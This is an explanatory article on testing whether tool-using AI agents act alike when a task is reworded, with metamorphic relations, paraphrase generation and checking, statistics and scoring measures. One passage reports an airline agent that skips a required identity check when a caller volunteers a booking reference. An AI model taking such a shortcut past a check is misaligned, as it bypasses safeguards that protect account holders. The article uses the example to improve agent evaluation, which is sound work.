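# Paraphrase invariance as a reliability test for tool-using AI agents

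## What it means for an agent to treat two wordings alike

Paraphrase invariance is the property that an AI agent takes equivalent actions when the same task is worded differently. A customer might write "cancel my subscription" or "end my plan", and an agent with this property would do the same thing to the account either way. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use this pair of requests in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* and argue that nobody could trust an agent with real customers if it failed on such rephrasings. Researchers test for the property by giving an agent several wordings of one task and comparing what it does.

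An agent here is a language model that calls tools in a loop, reading each result before the next step. A tool is a function outside the model, such as a web search, a database query or a payment system. A tool call is a structured request that names one tool and gives values for its arguments. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop for agents that talk to customers. At each turn, the agent either sends a message or makes a tool call, which may change the outside world or return an observation.

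Paddle's *Cancel a subscription*, a guide for software companies that use the billing service Paddle, lets us trace a request from its wording to the record it changes. An agent that receives "cancel my subscription" has to pick the right tool, since Paddle also offers ways to pause a subscription or remove items from it. The cancel tool needs a subscription ID, so the agent first looks up the customer's subscriptions. It then calls the tool with that ID and an optional effective_from argument, set to "next_billing_period" or "immediately". With "next_billing_period", the record keeps the status "active" and gains a scheduled cancellation. In Paddle's example, a subscription that began on 8 April 2024 would run until 8 May. With "immediately", the status changes to "canceled" right away.

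An agent's plan is the ordered set of tool calls it makes for a task, though some studies also use the word for a list of steps that the agent writes before acting. A paraphrase is a rewording meant to leave the goal, the constraints and every argument value unchanged. A paraphrase can still change the task, since it is quite easy to do so by accident.

### Testing without an answer key

Often nobody has written down the correct plan for a task, so a tester needs a way to find faults without it. Software engineers have had one since the 1990s. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) starts from the observation that testers often lack an oracle, a procedure that decides whether an output is right. One of its examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. It is hard to check that a route is the shortest in a large network. But if every link works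 in both directions, the tester can swap the start and the end and run the program again. If the two distances differ, the program has a bug, and the tester has found it without knowing the true distance.

Next to the expected distance in that example, Chen and colleagues note that the "path may not be the same". Two routes can be equally short, and the program may return either. Similarly, an agent can reach the same result by two different plans.

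Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, give the general form. Let f be the system under test, Rᵢ a relation between inputs and Rₒ a relation between outputs. A metamorphic relation is then the implication

Rᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)).

For paraphrases, the input relation Rᵢ means "x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁" and the output relation Rₒ means "f(x₁) = f(x₂)". Cho and colleagues found a violation when they asked GPT-4 whether one sentence about a man followed from another. It answered "neutral" to the original and "entailment" to the paraphrase. At least one of those answers is wrong, but the check doesn't show which.

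de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, carry the method over to what they call reasoning agents. They require of a rewording that any correct solution to the original problem stay correct for the new version, and the other way round. This is a useful definition of a paraphrase, since it refers to solutions and not to how similar the sentences look. Their 19 test problems come from subjects such as physics and economics and involve no tool calls, so the definition transfers to tool-using agents more readily than the results do.

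Two parts of the formula become harder to apply when an agent calls tools. The equals sign has to become "is equivalent to", because two runs may differ in details that don't matter, and someone has to decide which details those are. Also, f is no longer a function in the mathematical sense, because the same instruction can produce different runs.

A violation also doesn't show where the fault is. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) contrasts ordinary software, where a failing test points to a place in the code, with language models, where an engineer can refine the prompt or filter the output but the root cause remains somewhere in billions of parameters. With agents, an engineer must first determine whether anything went wrong at all.

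### Four reasons why plans differ

Suppose an agent schedules a cancellation for the end of the billing period after "cancel my subscription", but cancels immediately after "end my plan". The difference may have nothing to do with the wording, because an agent can behave differently when it receives the same instruction twice. This is called run-to-run variation. Much of it comes from deliberate randomness in how a language model picks its next word, which developers control with a setting called temperature. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove all of the variation. According to Rabanser and colleagues, the remaining sources are rounding that depends on the order of arithmetic operations, batch sizes that change with the load on the server, and the scheduling of parallel computations. A tester therefore has to run each wording more than once. The wording effect is the difference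 between paraphrases beyond the variation across repeated runs of one wording. De Zarzà and colleagues provide a baseline for this by including the unchanged problem among their "transformations".

Repeating the tests matters because some violations do not recur consistently. Cho and colleagues took 99,099 test groups that had violated a metamorphic relation and ran them nine more times. About 62% failed in at least six of the ten runs, and 28% failed in all ten. This shows that most of the violations were not flukes, but more than a third of the groups failed in five runs or fewer.

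A second possibility is that the two instructions mean different things, so a different plan is the right response. Cho and colleagues checked more than 900 violations by hand and judged 62% to be real faults. False alarms most often arose because a transformation had changed the text too much or too little. One misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile, a bigger change than a typical typing error. Whether a change preserves meaning also depends on the task. Swapping "tallest" for "highest" doesn't change the meaning of a question about buildings, but swapping "great" for "superb" in a film review may properly raise the score from a system that rates how positive the review is.

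The instruction may also leave the agent free to choose. Rabanser and colleagues describe a coding agent told to "add input validation to the login form". It might edit the page that the user sees, edit the checks on the server, or write the tests before either. Whoever gave the instruction probably won't mind which it does. In the cancellation example, the customer probably does care about the date, which the instruction doesn't mention. An instruction is underspecified when it leaves open something the user cares about, so that several plans fit it.

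An agent may also treat two wordings differently because it misreads one of them. Rabanser and colleagues imagine a booking agent that correctly handles "Book me a flight to NYC departing Friday morning" but fails to parse "Friday AM" in a colleague's version of the request, so it searches the wrong date and books the wrong flight. Both requests clearly ask for the same thing, and Rabanser and colleagues write that users should not have to discover "magic words".

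Of these four, only misreading is plainly a fault of understanding. But run-to-run variation can harm customers even when the agent understands the request. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that, with the same query and policy, approves a refund in three runs out of five and denies it in the other two.

A tester cannot tell from one pair of runs which of these explanations is right. Repeating each wording shows how much the agent varies from run to run, and having people or another model check the paraphrase shows whether its meaning changed. To tell whether the agent misread the instruction or chose between acceptable plans, the tester has to check each plan separately against the instruction. This brings back some of the need for an answer key, which metamorphic testing was supposed to remove.

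### How much sameness to ask for

A comparison of two runs can be strict or loose, and the same two runs can pass at one level and fail at another.

| Level | Two runs match if | What the comparison can get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same tools | both use the same tools, in any order | it accepts a run that cancels the wrong subscription |
| Same order | both use the same tools in the same order | it rejects a harmless change of order |
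| Same arguments | the calls also carry the same values | it may reject an omitted argument against its explicit default |
| Same final state | the records end up the same | it misses a forbidden shortcut along the way |

Developers already use versions of these levels to compare an agent with a reference plan. *Evaluation Criteria*, part of the documentation for Google's Agent Development Kit, describes three settings. EXACT requires the same calls with the same arguments in the same order and nothing extra. IN_ORDER requires the expected calls in sequence but allows others in between, and ANY_ORDER also allows the expected calls to come in any order. *Earth-Agent* (2025), a study of agents that work with Earth-observation data, similarly scores runs against human experts' plans by measuring which of the required tools the agent used, how much of the expert's sequence it followed, and whether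 tools and arguments match exactly.

These measures need some adjustment for paraphrase tests, because neither of the two runs is the reference. Suppose that with one wording the agent looks up the subscription and then cancels it, and with the other it already has the ID and cancels immediately with the same arguments. Both runs leave the customer's record in the same state. Under ANY_ORDER, the longer run passes if the shorter one is the reference, but the shorter run fails if the roles are reversed, because it lacks the lookup.

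Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models and found that agents were far more consistent from run to run in the types of action they chose than in the order they took them, a pattern the researchers call "what but not when". Comparisons of arguments also need to account for default values. With Paddle's tool, leaving out effective_from has the same effect as setting it to "next_billing_period", so comparing the raw text would show a difference that doesn't affect billing.

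Comparing final states avoids most of these problems. Keren and colleagues explain that under this approach, a task counts as solved if the world ends up in a state equivalent to a target state, which many different sequences of calls may reach. They acknowledge that the comparison ignores the path the agent took. The path sometimes matters. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller offered a booking reference unprompted. The final state is correct because the caller was the account holder, but a stranger who guessed a reference could have changed the booking the same way.

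The meaning of "equivalent" in the definition of paraphrase invariance depends on the task. For a refund, the final state and the required checks probably matter most. Even the order of the queries doesn't matter in a web search.

### Whether "end my plan" is the same request

Rabanser and colleagues present "Cancel my subscription" and "End my plan" as two ways of saying the same thing. That seems right in ordinary conversation, but it is less clear when the agent has a billing tool. Either request could mean ending the plan now or letting it run until the paid period ends.

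The tools' defaults don't settle the question, because they conflict. Paddle cancels at the next billing date unless the caller asks for immediate effect. *Cancel subscriptions*, a guide from the rival billing service Stripe, describes the opposite default, in which cancellation takes effect immediately unless the caller sets cancel_at_period_end to true. An agent that leaves out the optional argument would therefore end the subscription at different times depending on which service the company uses. A Stripe customer can undo a scheduled cancellation before the period ends, but nobody can reactivate a subscription once it is canceled. Stripe's dashboard also offers a partial refund, a full refund of the last payment or no refund, and neither wording indicates which to choose. Paddle also notes that when a company sells several products together, customers who say they want to cancel may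 only want to drop an add-on or some of their users.

Section 261 of the UK's *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* distinguishes between a consumer who has used a right "to cancel" a subscription contract and one who has used a right to bring it "to an end". Section 264 gives a right to cancel during cooling-off periods, one at the start of the contract and others linked to renewals. The subscription rules take effect in January 2027, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025). Hardly any customers will think of this distinction while typing, but a company that has to honor it may want its agent to find out which right applies.

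If the two runs disagree, a reader who takes "end my plan" to mean "let it run out" will attribute this to a real difference in meaning, while one who thinks neither sentence specifies a date will attribute it to an underspecified request. On either reading, the disagreement doesn't show that the agent misread anything. A fairer test would fix the date in both versions, for instance "cancel my subscription at the end of the current billing period" and "end my plan when the period I've paid for runs out". An agent that cancels immediately in response to either of those has made a mistake.

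### Invariant and wrong, or varied and right

An agent can pass a paraphrase test and still do the wrong thing. If it always cancels at once under both of those dated wordings, it is fully invariant, but its customers lose time they have paid for. Cho and colleagues saw this pattern in plain language tasks. In about 27% of their test groups, which covered paraphrasing and 35 other relations, the relation held although the model's original answer was wrong. Rabanser and colleagues make the broader point that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals the user never had. Invariance is at best necessary for reliability, and only at the right level of sameness.

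An agent often doesn't need to follow the same plan for two wordings of a request. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent which explores several routes may cope better with unexpected obstacles, or find a more efficient way, than one which always repeats the same sequence. For a brainstorming tool, producing the same ideas every time would be a defect. But they also note that when action sequences vary, reviewers find the work harder to check and roll back, even if the outcome is correct. They therefore let whoever deploys the agent drop path consistency from the overall score and keep it as a diagnostic. A company whose agent cancels subscriptions could reasonably do that for the order of lookups, while still requiring the same end date and the same identity check however the customer words the request.

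## How a paraphrase test is built and scored

A paraphrase test has five steps: choosing the tasks, writing several wordings of each, checking that the wordings still ask for the same thing, running the agent several times on every wording, and comparing the runs. A careless choice at any step can produce a difference between runs that looks like a fault in the agent.

### Choosing tasks

Testers usually take tasks from a benchmark, a published set of tasks with a scoring rule. Rabanser and colleagues use two, τ-bench and GAIA. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service while a second language model plays the customer, and a run succeeds only if the company's database ends up in the expected state. In GAIA, the agent answers questions that require web browsing, files or code, and a run succeeds if its answer matches the stored one apart from formatting. An earlier audit found errors in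 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions, so Rabanser and colleagues kept only the other 26. Ambiguous instructions are a particular problem in a paraphrase test because each wording may lead the agent to a different reasonable interpretation.

The environment should also stay the same from run to run. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave agents ten simulated tools, including a calendar and an email account, that always return the same output for the same input. Any difference between two runs then comes from the model. With a live search engine, changes in the search results could also cause differences.

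### Writing the paraphrases

Most testers use a language model to reword the tasks. Rabanser and colleagues defined four levels of rewording and had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task.

| Level | What changes | Temperature of the generator |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | synonyms, formality, active or passive voice, small restructuring | 0.7 |
| Medium | order of the information, sentence structure, perspective, mixed styles | 0.8 |
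| Strong | conversational rewrites, information left implicit, complete restructuring, personas | 0.9 |
| Naturalistic | typos, abbreviations, inconsistent capitals, sentence fragments, casual punctuation | 0.9 |

The main results use the naturalistic level, which tests whether an agent copes with both sloppy typing and different wording. The paraphrases are generated once and stored, so every agent receives the same ones. In τ-bench, the simulated customer is also told to keep up the style in later messages, for instance by using contractions and filler words at the strong level. The paraphrase therefore affects the whole conversation, and the simulated customer, which is a language model, may add some variation.

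The published examples show how easily a rewrite can change the task. One GAIA-style question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A naturalistic version asks, "whats the population of paris according to recent census data", so the agent no longer has to work out which city is meant. That hardly matters for Paris, but the same change could remove the difficult step from a harder question. In an airline example, the original customer has three checked bags. A strong version mentions "a few bags with me", three in total, but leaves out "checked". An agent that asks whether those bags are carry-ons is responding to a real difference between the two requests.

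In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, a study of instructions for robot arms, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave their generator stricter rules. It had to keep every object, material, spatial relation and goal, and add nothing. It also had to preserve vagueness, so if the original mentioned "the bowl" without specifying which one, the rewrite couldn't specify it either. They requested ten candidates for each of 40 tasks in each of five styles, from minimal word changes to complete restructuring. From the candidates that survived checking, they picked seven per task and style that were as different from one another as possible, because a set of near-copies would test little more than a single paraphrase.

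Templates give the tester more control than free rewriting does. In *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2026) used ALFWorld, a simulated household whose instructions all follow patterns such as "put a book in sidetable". They varied the wording of the action and the wording of the objects separately, then combined the two to produce 6,554 paraphrases of 226 instructions, in 29 types. If an agent handles "set a book in the sidetable" but fails on "put a novel in the end table", the tester knows that the object names caused the failure. But some types are paraphrases only in a loose sense. "Is the book in the sidetable yet?" is a request only if the agent treats it as a hint, and a literal reader would answer yes or no.

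It also helps to report results for each type separately. *Say It Another Way*, a 2025 study of questions answered without tools, found that switching between active and passive voice lowered accuracy by 7.34% on questions about disability and raised it by 3.1% on questions about sexual orientation. Averaging the two would have hidden most of this effect.

Some perturbations that researchers group with paraphrases are not rewordings. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) mixes rewording with irrelevant details and with customers who correct themselves halfway through. An agent that fails there may understand the new wording but mishandle the correction. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) leaves the words of the request unchanged. Its four variants remove extra whitespace, put labels around the request, or add a general sentence about using tools before or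 after it. They measure sensitivity to how the request is presented, and their effect is probably a lower bound on the effect of real rewording.

A good test also includes some wordings that should change the agent's behavior, because an agent that ignores its instructions would pass a test made up only of paraphrases. De Zarzà and colleagues include one transformation that may alter the meaning by adding contrasts with other scenarios or common misconceptions. Li and colleagues use a more direct control, leaving the scene as it is and giving the robot the instruction for another task. Some of their robots still completed the original task most of the time, so their tolerance of paraphrases was little evidence that they understood the instructions. For an agent with a billing tool, the equivalent control would be to change the cancellation date and check that the tool call changes with it.

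### Checking that the meaning survived

Rabanser and colleagues describe only one filter, which removes formatting debris and paraphrases shorter than ten characters. Li and colleagues put every candidate through two checks of meaning. The first uses a judge, a second language model that is given only the original and the candidate. It should accept the candidate only if a competent robot would have to do exactly the same thing in every situation. The second compares sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that similar texts get similar lists. Testers usually compare two embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way. Li and colleagues rejected any candidate with a cosine below 0.55.

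Of about 2,000 candidates, 118 were rejected, 115 by the judge and 3 by the embedding threshold. One rewrite used "drop" where the original called for careful placement. The judge rejected it because the manner had changed, although its cosine similarity to the original was 0.93.

Raising the threshold would not have solved this. The average cosine of accepted paraphrases was 0.95 for minimal word changes, 0.91 for natural rephrasings, and 0.86 for structural rewrites. A threshold high enough to catch "drop" would also reject many legitimate paraphrases, starting with the most thoroughly reworded. Embeddings can filter out off-topic candidates, but a tester needs another check to detect a changed verb or date.

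The judge also missed problems. One of the researchers labeled 240 paraphrases that the judge had accepted, without seeing which style each belonged to, and decided that 78 (32%) changed the task. That figure may be too high because it comes from one person, who knew the study's hypotheses and recorded no reasons. Li and colleagues recalculated their main results without the disputed paraphrases, and every result stayed within its original margin of error. Still, if close to a third of the accepted paraphrases change the task, a tester can't treat every changed plan as a mistake.

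For tool-using agents, a tester could make the check more specific by listing the goal, the constraints and every argument value in the original instruction before generating any paraphrases. They would then look for each item in the rewrite. The entry "three checked bags" would have exposed the error in the airline example above. The tester could also use the list to spot additions, like the one in the Paris question.

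### How often to run each wording

Rabanser and colleagues run each original task five times at temperature zero, where the provider allows that setting. Yagubyan runs each task ten times at temperature 1.0, the default for most providers, to measure agents as companies deploy them. Temperature zero reduces random variation, which makes the effect of wording easier to detect, but the results may understate how much agents vary in ordinary use.

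Longer tasks need more repetition. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports results for five models run with ten random seeds on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of tool calls. Single-turn scores were largely stable, but multi-turn scores varied by up to about 3%, since a small early difference can change the steps that follow. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) recommends several runs per task and a power analysis, which calculates how many runs are needed for a good chance of detecting an effect of a given size.

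### Separating the wording effect from chance

Suppose an agent choosing between two tools picks the first tool with probability 0.9 under one wording and 0.6 under another. If it runs once with each wording, the probability that only the first run picks that tool is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, and the probability that only the second run does is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. The two runs therefore disagree with probability 0.42. This doesn't mean that rewording changes the agent's choice 42% of the time, because two runs with the same wording can also disagree.

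But two runs of the same wording also disagree quite often. For the first wording the probability is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and for the second it is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. The average is 0.33. The wording effect is the excess, 0.42 − 0.33 = 0.09. In general, if the two probabilities are p and q, then

[p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)] − ½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] = (p − q)².

In the example, the excess is (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09. It is zero exactly when both wordings lead to the same probabilities, as a measure of the wording effect should be. Because squaring makes the effect look small, a tester should also report that the agent's preference moved by 30 percentage points.

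The tester has to repeat both wordings, because the result depends on which one is repeated. Repeating only the first would give an excess of 0.24 (0.42 − 0.18), but repeating only the second would give −0.06, as though rewording made the agent steadier.

With few runs, an excess can also arise by luck. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, describe a test for this that works with any model and any measure of similarity. The tester collects k outputs from each wording. They measure how similar the outputs of the original wording are to one another and how similar they are to the outputs of the paraphrase, then calculate how far apart those two sets of similarities lie. Next, they shuffle all 2k outputs into two random groups and repeat the calculation, B times in all. If the wording makes no difference, the real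 grouping should look like any of the shuffled ones. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles with a result at least as large) / (1 + B).

The shuffling reuses existing outputs, so it needs no further runs of the agent. The p-value is sound, but the effect size can depend on which wording the tester calls the original, because the baseline includes only that wording.

A tester needs roughly 30 runs per wording to distinguish a success rate of 0.9 from one of 0.6 on a single task, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Few studies can do that many, so researchers pool many tasks and draw conclusions about the average. This complicates the analysis because runs on paraphrases of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. When Li and colleagues accounted for how their choice of tasks might have affected the outcome, the margin of error on one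 of their main results more than doubled.

Repeated runs of the same prompt sometimes show that chance accounts for little of the variation across paraphrases. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) describes such a check on models that watch a robot at work and score its progress. The average standard deviation of their scores was 0.09 when the same question was repeated ten times and 0.52 across paraphrases of it.

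Comparing the effect of prompt changes with that of reruns requires both figures to be on the same scale. Chen, Qian and colleagues gave three models 150 tool-calling tasks and report that prompt changes produce 11 to 58 times as much spread as reruns. However, their rerun figure describes the total score over all 150 tasks, while their figure for prompt changes appears to describe individual tasks, and a total always varies far less than its parts. Their other published numbers allow a comparison of disagreement rates instead. For Llama 3.1 8B, two reruns disagree on about 0.1% of tasks, and a typical pair of prompt versions disagrees on about 2.7%. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the rates are roughly 1.3% and 3.4%. For Llama 3.3 70B, both are about 1%, so this comparison shows no visible wording effect, even though the published ratio for that model is 11.

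When a tester deliberately changes the meaning of an instruction, for instance by deleting a detail, reruns of the original are too weak a baseline. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found that changing a patient's gender in medical questions altered 14.9% of a model's answers, but paraphrasing a single sentence altered 14.1%, so the first figure does not show bias on its own. They recommend comparing any deliberate change with a paraphrase that alters about the same share of the text. To match a one-word change of gender, for example, they replaced "somewhat" with "fairly". When they reanalyzed an earlier medical study, they found 14 effects that exceeded the variation between repeated runs, but only 2 of those were also distinguishable from the effects of paraphrasing. They note that the two tests use different statistics, which may account for part of the gap.

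### Scoring success

The prompt robustness score of Rabanser and colleagues compares accuracy on the paraphrased tasks, Acc_para, with accuracy on the original tasks, Acc₀:

R_prompt = min(Acc_para / Acc₀, 1).

A score of 0.8 means the agent keeps 80% of its original success rate when users reword their requests. Because the score is a ratio, the same loss in percentage points lowers a weak agent's score more. A fall from 20% to 10% gives 0.5, and a fall from 90% to 80% gives 0.89. The score is capped at 1, so it doesn't show when an agent does better on the reworded requests.

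A more serious limitation is that the score depends only on how many tasks the agent solves, not which ones. For example, an agent might solve tasks 1 to 6 out of ten with the original wording and tasks 3 to 8 with the paraphrase. Accuracy is 60% both times, so the score is a perfect 1. But four outcomes changed, because the agent now fails tasks 1 and 2 and solves tasks 7 and 8. The new successes do not help users who needed task 1 or 2.

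In the study by Chen, Qian and colleagues, Gemini 3.5 Flash similarly went from 605 to 613 successes out of 750 between two prompt versions. The spread they report implies that 32 outcomes changed, with 20 gains and 12 losses. Reruns alone would account for about nine changes.

A tester can find these changes by comparing each task's outcome under the original wording with its outcome under the paraphrase. Li and colleagues apply McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks whose outcome changed and checks whether the losses and gains are too unequal to be chance. In the ten-task example, the test finds no difference because the two losses and two gains cancel out. The tester should therefore also report how many outcomes changed, next to the number that change between reruns of the same wording.

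Rabanser and colleagues have a separate score for how steady the outcomes are when the wording stays the same. If p̂ₜ is the share of successful runs on task t, and there are T tasks, then outcome consistency is

C_out = (1/T) Σₜ (2p̂ₜ − 1)².

A task contributes 1 if the agent always solves it or always fails it, but only 0.04 if the agent solves it in three runs out of five. For any one task, the formula equals 1 minus twice the probability that two runs disagree, so it measures the same run-to-run variation that the tester subtracts to find the wording effect.

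### Scoring plans and arguments

Rabanser and colleagues compare the plans of two runs with two measures. The first ignores order. It turns each run into a distribution p over action types, for example two-thirds lookups and one-third cancellations, and compares runs by their Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(p, q) = ½ Σₐ p(a) log₂[p(a)/m(a)] + ½ Σₐ q(a) log₂[q(a)/m(a)], where m = ½(p + q).

The divergence is 0 if both runs use the actions in the same proportions and 1 if they have no action in common. The score is 1 minus the average divergence over all pairs of runs and all tasks.

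The second measure does take order into account. It uses the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence of actions, a, into the other, b. Dividing by the length of the longer sequence keeps the result between 0 and 1:

d(a, b) = Levenshtein(a, b) / max(|a|, |b|).

The score is again 1 minus the average over pairs and tasks. Yagubyan's tool-sequence similarity applies the same calculation to tool names, so a tester can cautiously compare results from the two studies.

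Neither measure looks at the values that the agent passes to its tools. Yagubyan's argument consistency does. It lines up two runs step by step, collects the argument names and values of each call into the sets f and g, and computes

|f ∩ g| / |f ∪ g|,

the number of name–value pairs that both calls share, divided by the number that appear in either. The score is the average over all pairs of runs and all steps that both runs reach.

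These formulas can give very different scores to the same harmless change. Suppose an agent looks up a customer's subscription, looks up the refund policy and then cancels the subscription. In a second run, it does the two lookups in the opposite order and reaches the same final state. Turning one sequence into the other takes two edits out of three positions, so tool-sequence similarity is only 1/3. Argument consistency is also 1/3, because Yagubyan counts a step as 0 when the two runs call different tools. The Jensen–Shannon score is a perfect 1.

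Suppose instead that the second run begins with one extra lookup and then follows the original plan exactly. Tool-sequence similarity is 3/4, which seems fair, but argument consistency falls to 0 because the extra call shifts every later call one position away from its counterpart. A tester could avoid this by matching corresponding calls before comparing their argument values.

Argument consistency also gives important and trivial values equal weight. If one run cancels a subscription immediately and the other cancels it at the next billing date, the two calls share the subscription ID but differ in the date setting. One of the three distinct pairs matches, so the score is 1/3. If one run omits the date setting and the other states the default, the score is only 1/2, even though the difference is harmless.

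Language models can help judge whether two calls are equivalent. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) instructs a judge to treat "NYC" and "New York" as equal values and to ask whether both calls would produce the same result for the user. Such judges are fairly accurate. In *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026), GPT-4.1 labeled 93.9% of call pairs with the same tool but different arguments as contradictory, and a manual check of 30 pairs agreed with the model on 96.7%. But it also labeled 2.3% of identical pairs as contradictory. A program can match identical calls without error, so it seems best to leave only the remaining pairs to the judge. GPT-4.1 labeled all 695 pairs with different tools as contradictory, so a judge of this kind would probably label the swapped lookups as contradictory too.

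A paraphrase test can compare the final states an agent reaches under two wordings of the same task. Gupta writes this comparison as a formula, using a function v that takes the states before and after a run and returns 1 if the agent reached the goal and 0 otherwise. With S₀ as the starting state and S and S′ as the final states under the two wordings, the requirement is usually v(S, S₀) = v(S′, S₀). Read literally, this compares only success and failure. If an agent books the wrong flight under one wording and no flight under the other, v is 0 both times and the requirement holds. To catch that case, the tester has to compare the two final databases directly.

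### Which measure answers which question

| Question | Measure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Does rewording lower the success rate? | prompt robustness score | gains and losses that cancel out |
| Whose requests succeed or fail differently? | changed outcomes, counted task by task | two failures of different kinds |
| Does the agent use the same mix of actions? | Jensen–Shannon score | order and argument values |
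| Does it use the same tools in the same order? | tool-sequence similarity | whether a change of order matters |
| Does it pass the same values? | argument consistency | whether a different value matters |
| Does it produce the same result? | comparison of final states | skipped checks and other shortcuts |
| Is the wording responsible? | disagreement across wordings minus disagreement within them | which wording led to the right action |

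Rabanser et al. and Yagubyan designed their plan measures for repeated runs of one instruction. To apply them to paraphrases, a tester computes each measure for pairs of runs with different wordings and for pairs with the same wording, then takes the difference. For example, values of 0.42 and 0.33 give a difference of 0.09.

Tool-sequence similarity and argument consistency are most useful when two runs end in different final states. If two wordings led to different end dates, for example, these measures can help find the first call where the runs differed.

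## Studies of prompt wording without tools

Most research on how wording affects language models involves no tools. A tester varies the prompt around a question and scores the model's written answer. Agents run on the same kind of model, so wording that changes an answer may also change a tool call. The first large studies reported strong effects, but later work traced many of them to the scoring methods.

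### Early results on older models

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) kept the words of each prompt and changed only capitals, spaces and separators, such as the colon after "Passage". They tried ten formats on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. The median gap between the best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points, and for LLaMA-2-13B the gap reached 76 points. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one format, switching to a second format put the other model ahead by at least two points about 14% of the time.

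In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models on 39 tasks, using about 5,000 paraphrases of the task instructions. In one task, the model had to write a word that doesn't contain a given letter. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the accuracy of Flan-T5-large by an average of 28 points and raised that of Flan-T5-XL by 46. On another task, T0pp ranked first with one paraphrase and ninth with another, although the model rankings differed more between these two paraphrases than between any other pair.

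These models are several generations old, and both studies used strict scoring. Sclar and colleagues mostly checked which allowed answer had the highest probability. Mizrahi and colleagues accepted only exact matches on 29 of their 39 tasks.

### How much of the effect came from scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each benchmark, and scored the models in two ways. For multiple-choice questions, the rigid method compared the probabilities that a model gave to the answer options, without looking at what the model would write. This can be misleading when the templates ask for different kinds of reply. One template tells the model to answer "I have chosen option [choice]", and another ends with "Response:". After the first, the most likely next word is probably "I", so the probabilities of the letters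 at that point may be a poor guide to the model's choice.

In the other method, a judge model received the question, the correct answer and the model's written reply, and decided whether the reply matched the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy with rigid scoring ranged from 0.25, about what guessing among four options would give, to 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.28 across templates. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005.

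The ranking of models also became more consistent across templates. Hua and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two templates put the models in the same order and around 0 when the orders are unrelated. The table gives the average correlation over all pairs of templates for the four open models. The last column comes from a separate check in which people judged Gemma-2's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark.

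| Benchmark | Rank correlation, rigid scoring | Rank correlation, judge | Questions with the same correctness under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |

The judge removed most of the instability on ARC-Challenge but much less on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Automatic scoring can also give stable rankings. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, a program that recognizes equivalent expressions gave rankings as stable as the judge's.

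The standard deviation for the older Llama-2-7B-Chat fell from 0.14 to 0.02 when Hua and colleagues used the judge to score its answers, so newer models aren't the whole explanation. Strict scoring probably inflated some of the early results, although they did not rescore those experiments.

The wording of the answer options can also distort scores. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) addresses this by scoring each option in its most probable paraphrase. The method narrowed the gaps between English and Spanish scores for four open models with 70 to 120 billion parameters, which suggests that larger models still gain or lose points because of how an option is phrased.

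The templates in *Flaw or Artifact?* keep the wording of the question unchanged. For SimpleQA, a benchmark of factual questions, 11 of the 12 templates only add an introduction such as "Showcase your insight by addressing the upcoming question." Rewording the request itself, as when a customer writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription", may be a harder test.

### Stable averages and changing answers

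In the human check, correctness was the same under all 12 templates for 73% of questions across the six benchmarks. Hua and colleagues conclude that templates have minimal impact on correctness. But more than a quarter of the questions, including nearly half of the GPQA-Diamond questions, were answered correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others.

Twelve matching results is a demanding standard, since a single deviation is enough to fail it. The published agreement statistic, Fleiss' κ, allows a comparison of two templates at a time. It is defined as

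κ = 1 − D / [2p(1 − p)],

where D is the rate at which two templates disagree and p is the overall accuracy. The denominator is the disagreement that chance alone would produce, and it can't exceed ½. D is therefore at most ½(1 − κ). With κ = 0.81 for all benchmarks together and 0.67 for GPQA-Diamond, two randomly chosen templates disagree on no more than about 9% and 16% of questions.

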